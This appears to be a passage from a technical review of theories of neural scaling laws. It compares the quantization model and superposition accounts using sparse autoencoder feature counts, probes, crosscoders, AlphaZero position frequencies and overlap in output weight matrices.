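4. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with its likelihood under rival distributions, such as a log-normal, an exponential or a power law with a cut-off at the end.

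The maximum-likelihood estimate has a simple form. If f_min is the cut-off and n latents fire more often than that, then

s = (ln(f_1/f_min) + ln(f_2/f_min) + … + ln(f_n/f_min)) / n

so the slope is the average logarithm of how far the frequencies exceed the cut-off. (Clauset and colleagues work with the number of items at each frequency, and their exponent equals 1 + 1/s.) If the latents were independent, the standard error would be s/√n, or about 0.01 for 10,000 latents. Random error of that size is negligible compared with the differences in the table. What matters is the choice of range and whether a power law is the right shape in the first place.

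The range of ranks used for a fit can matter a lot. Suppose that the frequencies of 16,384 latents are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.22. A line drawn from rank 100 to rank 10,000 then has a slope of 0.74, the value measured for the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary. A straight-line fit to evenly spaced points in that range has an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of Peter and Søgaard's fits, even though the frequencies do not follow a power law.

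If the number of latents doubles to 32,768 and the distribution stays the same, the same two ranks lie closer to the common end, where the curve is flatter, and the predicted slope falls to 0.59. The measured slope was 0.57. If the frequencies had followed a power law with a fixed slope, the slope would have stayed at 0.74.

Two numbers are far too few to establish that firing frequencies are log-normal, and the two dictionaries might differ for other reasons. But this can be checked with existing data. The log-normal curve for the smaller dictionary has a slope of 0.51 between ranks 100 and 1,000, and 0.97 between ranks 1,000 and 10,000. A power law would give the same slope in both ranges.

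### Other causes of a power law

Even a curve that passed all four steps would not show where the power law came from. The most obvious source is Zipf's law for word frequencies. Latents that each respond to one word would have the same slope even if the subject model had learned nothing. Autoencoders trained on untrained networks consist mostly of such latents, so they would be a useful baseline. One could also recalculate each latent's firing frequency, weighting every distinct word equally. If the power law disappeared, it came from the word frequencies.

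Zipf's law can also arise from a more general mechanism that doesn't depend on words. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) shows that data usually follow the law when an unobserved variable influences what is observed, and that high-dimensional data of this kind must follow it under mild conditions. In text, this variable could be the language or the type of document. A researcher could look for this effect by measuring how often features fire in each kind of text, such as French prose or Python code. If the power law appeared only when the texts were pooled, the mixture would be the likely cause.

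Splitting divides one feature's occurrences among several latents, which changes the slope. Tiling can flatten the curve almost completely. In the allocation model, the number of latents a feature receives is proportional to its frequency to the power 1/(1+b). If those latents divide the feature's occurrences equally, each fires with a frequency proportional to the feature's frequency to the power b/(1+b). With b = 0.05, one feature could be a million times as common as another while its latents fired only about twice as often. Firing frequencies in real dictionaries vary much more than this, so their tiling can't be this extreme, but milder tiling would also make the measured slope too low.

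A researcher could limit the effect of splitting by measuring the slope only on latents that reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that autoencoders of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features in two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. But stable latents tend to be common ones, at least in GPT-2, so this selection could remove much of the rare end of the distribution.

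The training objective can also impose a power law. Ayonrinde found Zipf-like firing frequencies in existing autoencoders, then designed a type that gives each latent a quota of tokens set by the Zipf formula. This leaves no latents dead, but the firing frequencies follow Zipf's law by design. He also proposed an auxiliary loss that targets latents firing much less often than the formula predicts. Ordinary sparsity penalties and TopK limits impose no such formula, but they affect which latents are worth using, and so how often each one fires.

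Artificial data with known frequencies would show how strong this effect is. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a suitable generator, which gives features Zipf-distributed frequencies and strengths. It was built to compare how well different methods recover features. Dictionary learning was less stable on these data than on data with equally common features. The same generator could produce equal, log-normal and power-law frequencies. If the autoencoder returned a slope near 1 for all three, the slopes measured in language models would be very weak evidence that the underlying frequencies follow a power law.

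### Counting board positions in AlphaZero

Board games avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can count positions directly, without an autoencoder. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) used such counts to test the quantization model on AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates a position's outcome and suggests moves, which a search then explores further. They had previously found that playing strength rises as a power of the number of parameters.

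Researchers trained or reused agents of many sizes for four games and counted how often each position occurred. In Connect Four and Pentago, frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0. Random play also gave a power law, so the power law doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. If seven moves are available at every turn and players choose at random, each of the seven positions after one move occurs in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in one game in 49. Frequency then follows 1/rank in a series of steps, which the actual rules of the game smooth out.

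In the quantization model, loss does not fall as a power law when the slope is 1 or less, yet the agents still improved with size. This doesn't clearly contradict the model, because the improvement was in playing strength rather than loss, and the slope describes how often positions occur, not how often skills are needed. A single skill, such as spotting three pieces in a row, helps in many Connect Four positions.

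Neumann and Gros could also change the frequencies, which is very hard to do with natural language. AlphaZero has a temperature setting that controls how randomly it picks moves. At low temperatures the agents repeat the same games more often, and the frequencies of the remaining positions fall more steeply. When the researchers lowered the temperature of trained Connect Four agents, the exponent relating playing strength to size changed along with the slope of the frequency curve. They compared only temperatures at which the agents still chose good moves, and concluded that the change in frequencies caused the change in the exponent.

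The relation departed from the straight line that the quantization model predicts. At the lowest temperatures, repeated games accounted for 75% to 90% of all positions visited, so the slope described only a small part of play. The intervention also changed only the positions that trained agents encountered in test games. It supports the claim that the frequencies of test cases affect the scaling exponent, but does not show how the networks had divided their capacity during training.

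The order of learning gives better support. The networks predicted outcomes more accurately for common positions than for rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game, when far more continuations are possible. The time a conventional program needed to solve a position fell exponentially with its frequency rank, so the networks did best on the positions that were hardest to solve by search. This makes it less likely that they simply learned easy things first.

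However, the loss rose smoothly with rank. If each position were a skill, the quantization model would predict low loss up to a rank proportional to network size, then a sudden jump. Neumann and Gros think the result differs from this prediction because positions are not independent skills. They may be right, but a network without discrete skills would produce the same smooth curve if it improved gradually wherever it had more examples.

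The other two games, Oware and Checkers, fit the model less well. Beyond a certain size, larger agents played worse. In both games players remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few positions, and these late positions become very common. In Oware they form a bump in the rank-frequency curve, starting after rank 100. Larger Oware agents predicted the late positions better than smaller agents did, but predicted the early ones worse. Yet the early positions included the most common ones and mattered more for winning.

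In the quantization model, a larger network keeps every skill a smaller one has. The largest Oware agent learned the early positions at first, but its loss on them rose later in training. Neumann and Gros suspect this happens because AlphaZero learns from its own games. As it improves, the expected outcome of an early position changes, while the outcome of a late position is usually already decided. Language models train on fixed text, so they may not forget in this way.

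Positions were also an imperfect substitute for skills in practice. Removing all late turns from the Oware training data did not solve the problem, possibly because the skills that large agents learned too well only partly overlap with late positions. Even where every frequency could be counted exactly, the researchers did not know what the networks' skills were.

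## Comparing features in models of different sizes

An ideal test of the scaling theories would compare models of several sizes that share a design and training text, using a counting tool that works equally well on all of them.

Gao and colleagues come close to this with a series of OpenAI models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, that share its architecture and training setup. They took activation vectors from a layer five-sixths of the way through each model and scaled them to the same length. They report error as a share of the error from always predicting the average vector, so an error of 0.3 means 30% of the variance remains unexplained.

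### Error against dictionary size

For GPT-4, they fitted one formula to autoencoders with different numbers of latents, n, and different numbers of active latents, k. With the constants rounded, it is

error = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^(−h) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085), where h = 0.017 + 0.042 · ln k

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second is a floor that remains however many latents are added. The table gives values calculated from the unrounded formula.

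| Active latents, k | Exponent, h | Floor | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The error exponent must depend on something besides the frequencies of GPT-4's features, because it changes with k and those frequencies do not. In the allocation model of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, an autoencoder that finds only discrete features has an error exponent equal to the rank-frequency slope minus 1. Under that model, the slope would be 1.16 from the first row and 1.22 from the last, even though the features are the same.

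The formula doesn't contain a total number of features either. If GPT-4 had exactly a million discrete features, the error should stop falling at about a million latents, but the formula's first term keeps shrinking as latents are added. Gao and colleagues also trained a dictionary of 16 million latents, but they left it out of this series because they lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped improving. Larger dictionaries also need more training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed rose roughly as n^0.65, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. A comparison that gave every dictionary the same number of tokens would therefore put the largest ones at a disadvantage.

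### Larger models need more latents

With k fixed at 32, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their exponents were also worse, so the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The quantization model predicts both results if features correspond to skills. Suppose that a small model has the million most common features on a list with slope 1.35, that a larger model has the ten million most common, and that all features are equally strong. If each dictionary captures the most common features first, 100,000 latents leave over 40% more variance unexplained in the larger model, because its dictionary misses nine million more features. The larger model needs about 220,000 latents to match the smaller one's error. Between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, the error falls with an exponent of 0.51 in the small model and 0.41 in the large one, because the small model's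 dictionary is closer to covering all of its features.

However, width alone could produce a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. In a model with 512 dimensions, 32 arbitrary perpendicular directions capture about 6% of an unstructured vector, compared with 0.8% in a model with 4,096. An autoencoder chooses better directions, but a fixed k still makes reconstruction easier in a narrow model. Under strong superposition, a wider model could need a larger dictionary even if it had exactly the same features as a narrower one.

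The number of features present at once matters too. Suppose both models draw on the same list of features, but an average token has 32 of them in the small model and 64 in the large one. With one latent per feature and k = 32, the autoencoder for the large model would leave half the variance unexplained even if its dictionary contained every feature. It could improve only by adding many latents for common combinations of features. A larger share of unstructured noise would also worsen the exponent because, as Gao and colleagues note, the error on such noise hardly falls as the dictionary grows.

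Repeating the experiment with several values of k for each subject model would help distinguish between these explanations, as would testing untrained networks of the same widths. If untrained networks showed the same pattern, learned features could not be the cause.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder looked nearly perfect on a common measure, because its reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the loss increase caused by setting the activations to zero. If GPT-4's reducible loss falls with compute at the Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, a tenfold cut in compute raises that loss by about 50%. Whatever GPT-4 gained from its last tenfold increase in compute could therefore lie entirely in activity that the autoencoder did not capture.

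### Public collections of autoencoders

Researchers can also compare models using dictionaries that others have already trained, such as those in Gemma Scope and, for Llama-3.1-8B, *Llama Scope* (2024). The total in *Llama Scope*'s subtitle, "Millions of Features", depends on how many autoencoders its creators trained and how many latents they gave each one.

Such collections usually cover many places in a model, because tracing a computation requires dictionaries for each step. *Llama Scope* gives this as a reason for training autoencoders at multiple sites. A feature that persists through ten layers may then appear in ten dictionaries. If one model has 20 layers and another has 40, a dictionary of 32,000 latents at every layer gives totals of 640,000 and 1.28 million, even if both models have the same features. The total also depends on whether researchers use a fixed dictionary size or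 a fixed multiple of the model's width. These collections are still useful for comparing models, but a researcher would have to match individual latents and test how the matches change with dictionary size.

### Looking for named features in seven models

Researchers can avoid dictionaries by starting with a list of features and looking for each one in every model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people such as gender and occupation.

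For each feature, they trained a linear probe on 256 neurons from one layer, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe until one neuron was left. They scored each probe on text not used in training, with a measure that is high only if the probe finds most cases and raises few false alarms. If a probe on one neuron scores nearly as well as a probe on 256, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that feature.

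On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the pattern varied:

- Factual features and some features of context, such as programming languages, gained dedicated neurons only in larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size.
- Some simple features of the text's form were concentrated in fewer neurons in the smallest models than in the larger ones.
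- Other features gained or lost a dedicated neuron with no clear relation to size.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the first two patterns with the quantization model. On this view, even small models have learned parts of speech, while models learn facts about people later because those facts help less often. They attribute the third pattern to splitting: a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, where a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and internet posts that use capitals for emphasis. This splitting would occur in the subject model itself, so it differs from the splitting an autoencoder produces when it gets more latents. They did not test the explanation directly.

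A feature that has a dedicated neuron only in the larger model may also exist in the small one. Under strong superposition, the small model could represent a person's occupation across many shared neurons, and the larger model could have room to separate it. The 256-neuron probes can help test this. If they work equally well in both models, the small model probably has the feature in a more spread-out form. If they fail in the small model, it more likely lacks the feature, although interference can also make a probe fail.

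The factual features raise a different difficulty, which is that one probe can cover many separate facts. Recognising athletes by name requires information about thousands of people, most of whom appear rarely in the training data. A probe for "athlete" counts all this as one feature, whereas the quantization model might count it as thousands of skills. A rising score could therefore mean that the model has gained many small facts instead of one feature. A probe can also pick up a feature broader than its label. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe trained to separate politicians from random words may pick up a feature for people in general. A small model could then pass the test with a coarser feature than the large model uses.

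The larger models also have more neurons and layers to search. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, and each model's reported score comes from its best layer. Testing on unseen text limits the number of chance matches but doesn't remove the advantage of choosing among more layers.

The same feature can matter far less in a larger model. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron for French text in the smallest model, the loss on French rose by 8%. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron raised it by 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. The similarity of these ratios may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the larger model spread its knowledge of French over more neurons. A count that included only neurons with an effect above 1% would include French in the smallest model but not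 in the largest.

### Using probes to find the rarest feature a model has learned

A list of 100 features, most of them common, is too short to estimate a total. But probes could measure how rare a feature can be before a model fails to learn it, and the theories make different predictions about this limit. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent, the quantization model predicts that a network with ten times the parameters should learn skills 22 times rarer. Weak superposition predicts features only about 6 times rarer, because the larger network gains fewer features. Under strong superposition the limit shouldn't change, since even the small model represents every feature.

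Rare features are easier to study with probes than with an autoencoder, because a researcher can search a large body of text for examples and build a test set from them. The study would need hundreds of features whose frequencies span several orders of magnitude, and several training runs at each model size. Strong superposition could still produce an apparent shift, because wider models have less interference, which makes rare features easier to read. Comparing probes that use few neurons with probes that use many would help detect this.

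### Matching latents between models

Probes find only the features that someone thought to look for. To find out whether a larger model has features that nobody expected, a researcher could train an autoencoder on each model, run both models on the same text, and pair the latents that are active on the same tokens. The latents' directions can't be compared directly, because the activation vectors of models of different widths have different numbers of dimensions.

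Splitting can make old features look new in this test. Suppose one latent in the small model is active on 1% of tokens, and three latents in the large model each cover a third of those tokens. Each of the three has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the original latent. With a threshold of 0.7, the researcher would record three new features and one lost feature, although the three together cover the same tokens as the original.

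Gurnee and colleagues suggest predicting a coarse neuron from a sum of a few finer ones, and the same method would work for latents. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the large model has split a feature that the small model already had.

Any match rate between two models also has to be compared with the rate between autoencoders trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found close matches for only 42% of latents between two runs on the same Pythia layer, so a rate of 40% between two models could mean that they share nearly all the features autoencoders can find reliably.

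Crosscoders avoid separate dictionaries. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes activations from two models at once and rebuilds both from one set of latents:

f = ReLU(W_A · x_A + W_B · x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A · f and x̂_B = D_B · f

Each latent has one direction in model A and another in model B. If its direction in A has near-zero length, the latent describes something that only B represents. The proportion of such latents seems to measure directly how much the larger model has added.

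But the proportion of latents that are shared depends on the dictionary size. A latent for a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while a latent for an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. If features are equally strong in both models, an exclusive feature has to be about twice as common as a shared one to reduce the total error by the same amount. According to the quantization model, the features exclusive to the larger model are also the rarest. If the small model has 1 million features and the large one has the same million plus 9 million rarer ones, an ideal crosscoder with 1 million latents would find only shared features. With 4 million latents, 25% would be shared, and with 10 million, 10%. A finding that two models share almost all their features would therefore mean little unless it held as the dictionary grew.

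### Text on which the larger model does better

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare models by their predictions instead of their activations. It compares 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of two open model families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, on about 80 million words of varied text.

Tjuatja and Neubig described each word by 770 numbers. Of these, 768 came from a separate language model, Longformer, and represented the word in its context. The other two were the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. The researchers then gave the probabilities more weight and trained an autoencoder with 3,000 latents on these descriptions. They kept a latent only if, on the words that activated it most, one model's probability was typically higher than the other's by at least 0.1 or by a factor of at least about 2.7. Claude labelled the groups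 of words, and the researchers corrected the labels or discarded groups that didn't make sense.

In both families, the larger model did better on more of the remaining groups than the smaller one did. It was better at archaic spellings, vernacular speech and bibliography formatting, among other things. This fits the idea that larger models learn rarer skills. The smaller Llama model was better at predicting sequences of tabs in narrative text, which is unexpected under the quantization model, but this could be chance because there was only a single pair of training runs.

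Tjuatja and Neubig compare both models on the same list of text categories, so they avoid training a different dictionary for each model. The list still depends on what Longformer can distinguish. The latents also describe kinds of text, and one kind may require many skills or only part of one.

The method is also better at detecting large improvements on a few words than small improvements on many. The loss per word, calculated from the reported results, fell by about 0.12 between the two Llama sizes and 0.11 between the two OLMo sizes. If the larger Llama model's loss were 0.12 lower on every word, a word's probability would rise from 0.50 to only 0.56, and the method would exclude it. Reduced interference might well produce such small gains across many words. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest that much of the gap between sizes could come from noisy, less coherent differences.

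In their other comparisons, the number of differences was only loosely related to the loss. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had nearly equal losses but produced the largest number of distinct groups. The chat version of the smaller Llama model had a much higher loss than the original, yet it did better in 17 of the 26 groups. The number of differences found between a small and a large model is therefore a poor estimate of how many skills explain the gap in loss.

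### Three accounts of what scale adds

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud considers three possibilities for what larger networks learn. They may learn ever rarer features, which is the assumption behind the original quantization model. They may have about the same number of features as smaller networks, but different ones. Or they may learn mechanisms that are useful on common text but hard to learn.

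If scale adds ever rarer features, a large model should have nearly all of a small model's features, and its additional features should be rarer than those. For example, if a small network has learned exactly the 10,000 most useful skills on a list with slope 1.35, every skill a larger network adds would help on fewer than about one token in 870,000. Tjuatja and Neubig found better predictions of archaic spelling, which fits this account, as do some of the factual neurons in Pythia. However, neither study shows that the additions are confined to rare text, which must be true for the account to hold.

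A mechanism that is common but hard to learn would be an exception to that frequency limit. If several training runs of a larger model all had a mechanism that helped on one token in a thousand, and the smaller models consistently lacked it, frequency alone could not explain the order of learning. The composite parity task is a small example, in which networks learned the composite skill last even though it was as common as the others. To look for such mechanisms in language models, a researcher could plot the frequencies of the features or skills that first appear at each model size. Under the first account, these additions would all be rarer than a limit that falls steadily as models grow, whereas hard mechanisms would appear at any frequency. This test needs a fair sample of the additions, but not a total count.

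Some mechanisms might be hard to learn because they require many steps. If so, deeper networks should learn them more easily than wide, shallow networks of the same size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on its overall loss, which is some evidence against the idea that mechanisms needing many layers explain most of the improvement with size. Mechanisms could also be hard to learn for other reasons, such as needing many parameters within one layer.

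If larger networks replace the features of smaller ones, many of the small model's features should have no counterpart in the large model, even as a sum of finer features. This loss would have to exceed the mismatch between repeated runs on a single model, and the total number of features would have to stay roughly constant. Gao and colleagues' impressions are compatible with some replacement. In GPT-2 small they found latents for quoted text and broken repetition patterns, while GPT-4 tended to have more complex latents, including some for concepts in several languages and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they did not match latents between the two models, and GPT-4 may well have the simpler ones too. They also report that many latents, especially in GPT-4, responded to a mixture of things, so even equal counts of latents would not have been counts of equivalent units.

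Another possibility, under strong superposition, is that larger models have the same features as smaller ones. A perfect match between two models' features would fit this account, but it would explain the larger model's lower loss only if the overlaps between features had also shrunk at the predicted rate.

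## Measuring overlap in output weights instead of counting features

Under strong superposition, larger networks do better because their features overlap less, so a test has to measure overlap. Researchers can measure one set of overlaps without an autoencoder by comparing the rows of a language model's output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation vector by each row and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If two tokens have rows that point in similar directions, raising one token's score tends to raise the other's.

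Liu and colleagues treat each token as a basic feature and its row in the output weight matrix as that feature's direction. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, but the rows have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap if the model represents most of its tokens.

### Overlap and loss in four model families

They examined four open families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and four sizes of GPT-2. In every model, even the shortest row of the output weight matrix had a length above zero, so they concluded that the models represent all their tokens, which is strong superposition. The average row length hardly depended on width.

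They then squared the cosine between every pair of rows and averaged the results. This mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. They fitted no line to the noisy data, so there is no exponent for the overlap itself.

For the loss, they ran each model on four collections of text and fitted

L = C · m^(−w) + floor

with the same C and the same width exponent w for all the models. Each of the 16 combinations of family and text had its own floor, which makes 18 fitted constants. The theory predicts w = 1.

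| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a non-zero row | Nearly all | All |
| Mean squared overlap | Proportional to 1/m | Roughly so, with no fitted exponent |
| Width exponent, four families | 1 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Width exponent, Chinchilla | 1 | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Rank-frequency slope of tokens | Up to about 1.5 | Close to 1 |

The Chinchilla width exponent is the parameter exponent, 0.35, times 2.52, because the number of parameters in those models grows with width m as m^2.52. Liu and colleagues describe both width exponents as close to 1, though each is about two standard errors below it. Wider models are usually deeper too, so neither exponent measures the effect of width alone.

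### What would have refuted the claim

Weak superposition predicts that only about m rows are non-zero, so in a model with 50,000 tokens and a width of m = 768, over 98% of the rows would be zero. But a non-zero row is weak evidence that the model represents the token. Training lowers a token's score wherever the token would be wrong, which changes its row even if the model never learns when to use the token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the usual language-modelling loss tends to make rows non-zero even for unimportant tokens.

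The overlap test is also hard to fail, because random directions already have a mean squared overlap of 1/m and training can barely lower it. An untrained model with random rows would show the predicted overlap at every width, even though its loss would be near 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000.

However, the average could have come out too high. If every row had a cosine of 0.32 with one shared direction and was otherwise random, the mean squared overlap would be 0.0113 at a width of 1,000 and 0.0107 at 4,000, so quadrupling the width would hardly reduce it. The measurements are evidence against that kind of persistent clustering, but they do not show that training arranged the rows to reduce interference.

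The spread of the overlaps is more informative than their average square. If directions are equally spaced, every overlap has the same size, about 1/√m. Overlaps between random directions have the same average square, but they vary in size and their average size is only 0.80/√m. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps of strongly represented features in their toy networks mostly varied less than those of random vectors. They also computed the mean and variance of overlap sizes for the language models, which would allow the same comparison there.

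Another weakness is that the average gives every pair of tokens equal weight. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the 1,000 most common of 50,000 tokens make up about 66% of text, but pairs of these tokens make up only 0.04% of all pairs. The average therefore mostly describes pairs of rare tokens, which have little effect on the loss.

The loss exponent was a riskier prediction, since a value of 0.3 or 2 would have been strong evidence against the theory. But many things change as models get wider, so the decrease in overlap may not be what causes the loss to fall, even if both fall at the same rate.

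### How much loss the overlap could cause

The size of the loss provides a further check. To connect overlap with the loss of a language model, Liu and colleagues consider an ideal case in which the final activation vector has length 1 and points exactly along the correct token's row. If all rows have length r, the loss is

ln(1 + Σ e^(r(c_j − 1)))

where the sum runs over the wrong tokens and c_j is the cosine between token j's row and the correct one. Expanding this for small overlaps gives one term in c_j and another in c_j². They argue that the first reflects which tokens can replace one another in text and doesn't depend on width, while the second falls as 1/m.

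With 50,000 tokens and random directions in 1,000 dimensions, overlap adds at most about 0.04 to this loss, whatever the value of r. A network of that width with 16 layers has about 190 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the refitted Chinchilla formula gives it a reducible loss of about 0.64. The argument therefore explains the exponent much better than the amount of loss, although the ideal case leaves out contexts with several plausible next tokens, where interference may add more loss.

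### Tokens compared with other features

The tokenizer fixes the vocabulary before training, so the number of tokens cannot grow with the model. Strong superposition predicts a constant number of features, but when tokens are the features, the number is constant by construction. The output matrix therefore can't show whether larger models represent more facts, topics or grammatical patterns.

The choice of tokens as features also affects whether the theory should apply. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied toy networks with many equally common features. They found that narrow networks represented only some of the features and gave the others almost no weight. Wider networks represented more features, until all of them were represented. The loss fell slowly before that point and roughly as 1/m after it.

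Leaving out a feature costs a fixed amount whenever the feature is present. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of features present at once and shrinks with width. The two costs balance at a critical width proportional to

E · ln(n/E)

where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present. Guo and colleagues derived this by treating interference as random noise, and their trained networks agreed with it. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the rare ones last and the critical width was larger.

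If the features are 50,000 tokens and only one is present at a time, the formula gives a critical width of about 11, times a constant of order one. Every language model is far wider than that. But with a million features, 300 of them present at once, it gives about 2,400, which is within the range of real models' widths. (Templeton and colleagues found slightly fewer than 300 active latents per token in Claude 3 Sonnet.) So small language models could be below the critical width for their internal features even though they represent every token.

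This complicates both kinds of measurement. Below the critical width, the toy networks still represented more features than they had dimensions, and in Guo and colleagues' approximation, those features overlap by roughly 1/m. Yet the loss does not fall as 1/m, because most of it comes from features the networks don't represent. The number of represented features also rises with width in this range, so a growing count would be compatible with heavy superposition. Strong superposition predicts a constant count only above the critical width.

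Guo and colleagues did not test the transition in language models, but they point to distillation experiments by Sarkar and Deka (2026), in which small networks learned to imitate a language model. Networks narrower than a similar critical width reached a loss floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to discarded features.

### The rest of the network

In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix. They object that the study did not measure the intermediate layers and that its results do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

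Toy results do not yet give a single prediction for how loss depends on the number of features present. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, loss above the critical width grew approximately with the square of that number. In the earlier networks of Liu and colleagues, it grew roughly in proportion to the number. The earlier tests had fewer than eight features present on average, while the squared relation assumes many, so the two results may apply to different conditions. A test on language models would have to establish which conditions hold.

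The 2025 theory covers only the loss from representation. A follow-up published before the review, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), tries to separate that from the loss the layers add. It refits about 200 Chinchilla data points with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, closer to 1 than when width and depth were combined, and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3.

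They explain the depth term by averaging. If each layer makes a similar small correction with its own independent error, the squared error of the combined result is inversely proportional to the number of layers. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers turned the activation vector by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the average turn shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth, and successive changes were only weakly correlated. These results fit averaging better than a sequence in which each layer handles a more abstract task than the last, but they say they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same results. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that their work does not explain why the layers behave alike. It also cites a theory of simpler, linear-attention models in which the depth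 exponent does depend on a power law in the data.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the terms into a general formula:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + floor

where D is the number of training tokens and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the data term to the way training slows as a model's predictions become more confident. Their hypothesis is that these exponents are the same for a wide range of data and designs, while feature frequencies mainly affect the constants c_D, c_m and c_ℓ.

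The formula also changes the predicted exponent for parameters. A network has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss terms for both fall as N^(−1/3). The refitted Chinchilla exponent is 0.348 ± 0.02, which is closer to 1/3 than to the 0.40 that width alone would give. At the best ratio of width to depth, the width term is twice the depth term. If training compute is also divided optimally, data, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1, so interference, which produces the width term, would account for only a third of it.

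Liu and Gore found that the formula with fixed exponents fits Pythia, Chinchilla and a third family, Farseer, but support for the separate width term is uneven. Pythia covers a limited range of sizes, and Farseer keeps width proportional to depth, so its losses do not distinguish the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and Gore also left out Chinchilla runs with too little training data. They present the hypothesis as plausible and in need of further verification.

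None of these fits measures overlap inside the network. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, come closer with F, a measure that covers the whole network. F combines how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each input with how far the responses to different inputs coincide. They trained language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among models with the same number of parameters, the correlation between F and loss was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million.

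F measures more than overlap, because weaker responses also lower it. In one of the toy experiments, a predictor that ignored its input and always returned the average had an F of zero and a loss of 0.992, slightly lower than the trained network's 0.993. A low F can therefore mean that a network has learned little about individual features.

The language models in that study read single bytes, so their vocabulary is 256. Such models could provide a clear test of whether token overlap explains the fall in loss, because a model with a width of at least 256 can make all its token rows perpendicular. If the loss kept falling as 1/m well beyond that width, overlap between tokens could not be the reason, though overlap between other features still could be.

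### Overlap measurements compared with counts

Measuring overlap in the output matrix avoids most of the choices that distort feature counts. It needs no dictionary size, sparsity setting or rule for dead latents, and anyone who downloads the same weights will get the same overlaps. But the researcher has to accept the tokenizer's vocabulary as the list of features.

To apply the method to features inside the network, researchers would need the features' directions, which they usually find by training an autoencoder. Splitting would at least have little effect on the average. Suppose a dictionary has a million latents in 4,000 dimensions, and every feature has split into ten latents with cosines of 0.9 between them. These pairs would raise the mean squared overlap by only about 3%. But a large set of random directions would give nearly the same average, so the average would be little help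 in judging whether the latents matched real features.

The overlaps in the output matrix are not evidence against the quantization model, because a network could learn more skills as it grew and still have well-spread token rows. The loss exponent does not distinguish the theories either, since the quantization model can produce an exponent of 1/3 if skill frequencies have a slope of 1.33. In the 2025 version of the strong-superposition account, the two theories could describe different parts of the loss, one part coming from interference in the representation and the other from skills missing in the layers.

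Liu and Gore's formula is harder to reconcile with that combination, because it explains the depth term by averaging rather than by missing skills. It also predicts that loss depends on a network's shape as well as its number of parameters. Suppose a network of width 1,024 with 16 layers has the best shape for its size, which is close to their estimate for Chinchilla. A network of width 2,048 with 4 layers has the same number of parameters, but its width term is half as large and its depth term four times as large, so the part of the loss that depends on model size is about 67% higher. The simplest quantization model predicts no difference, since it assumes that the number of skills depends only on the number of parameters.

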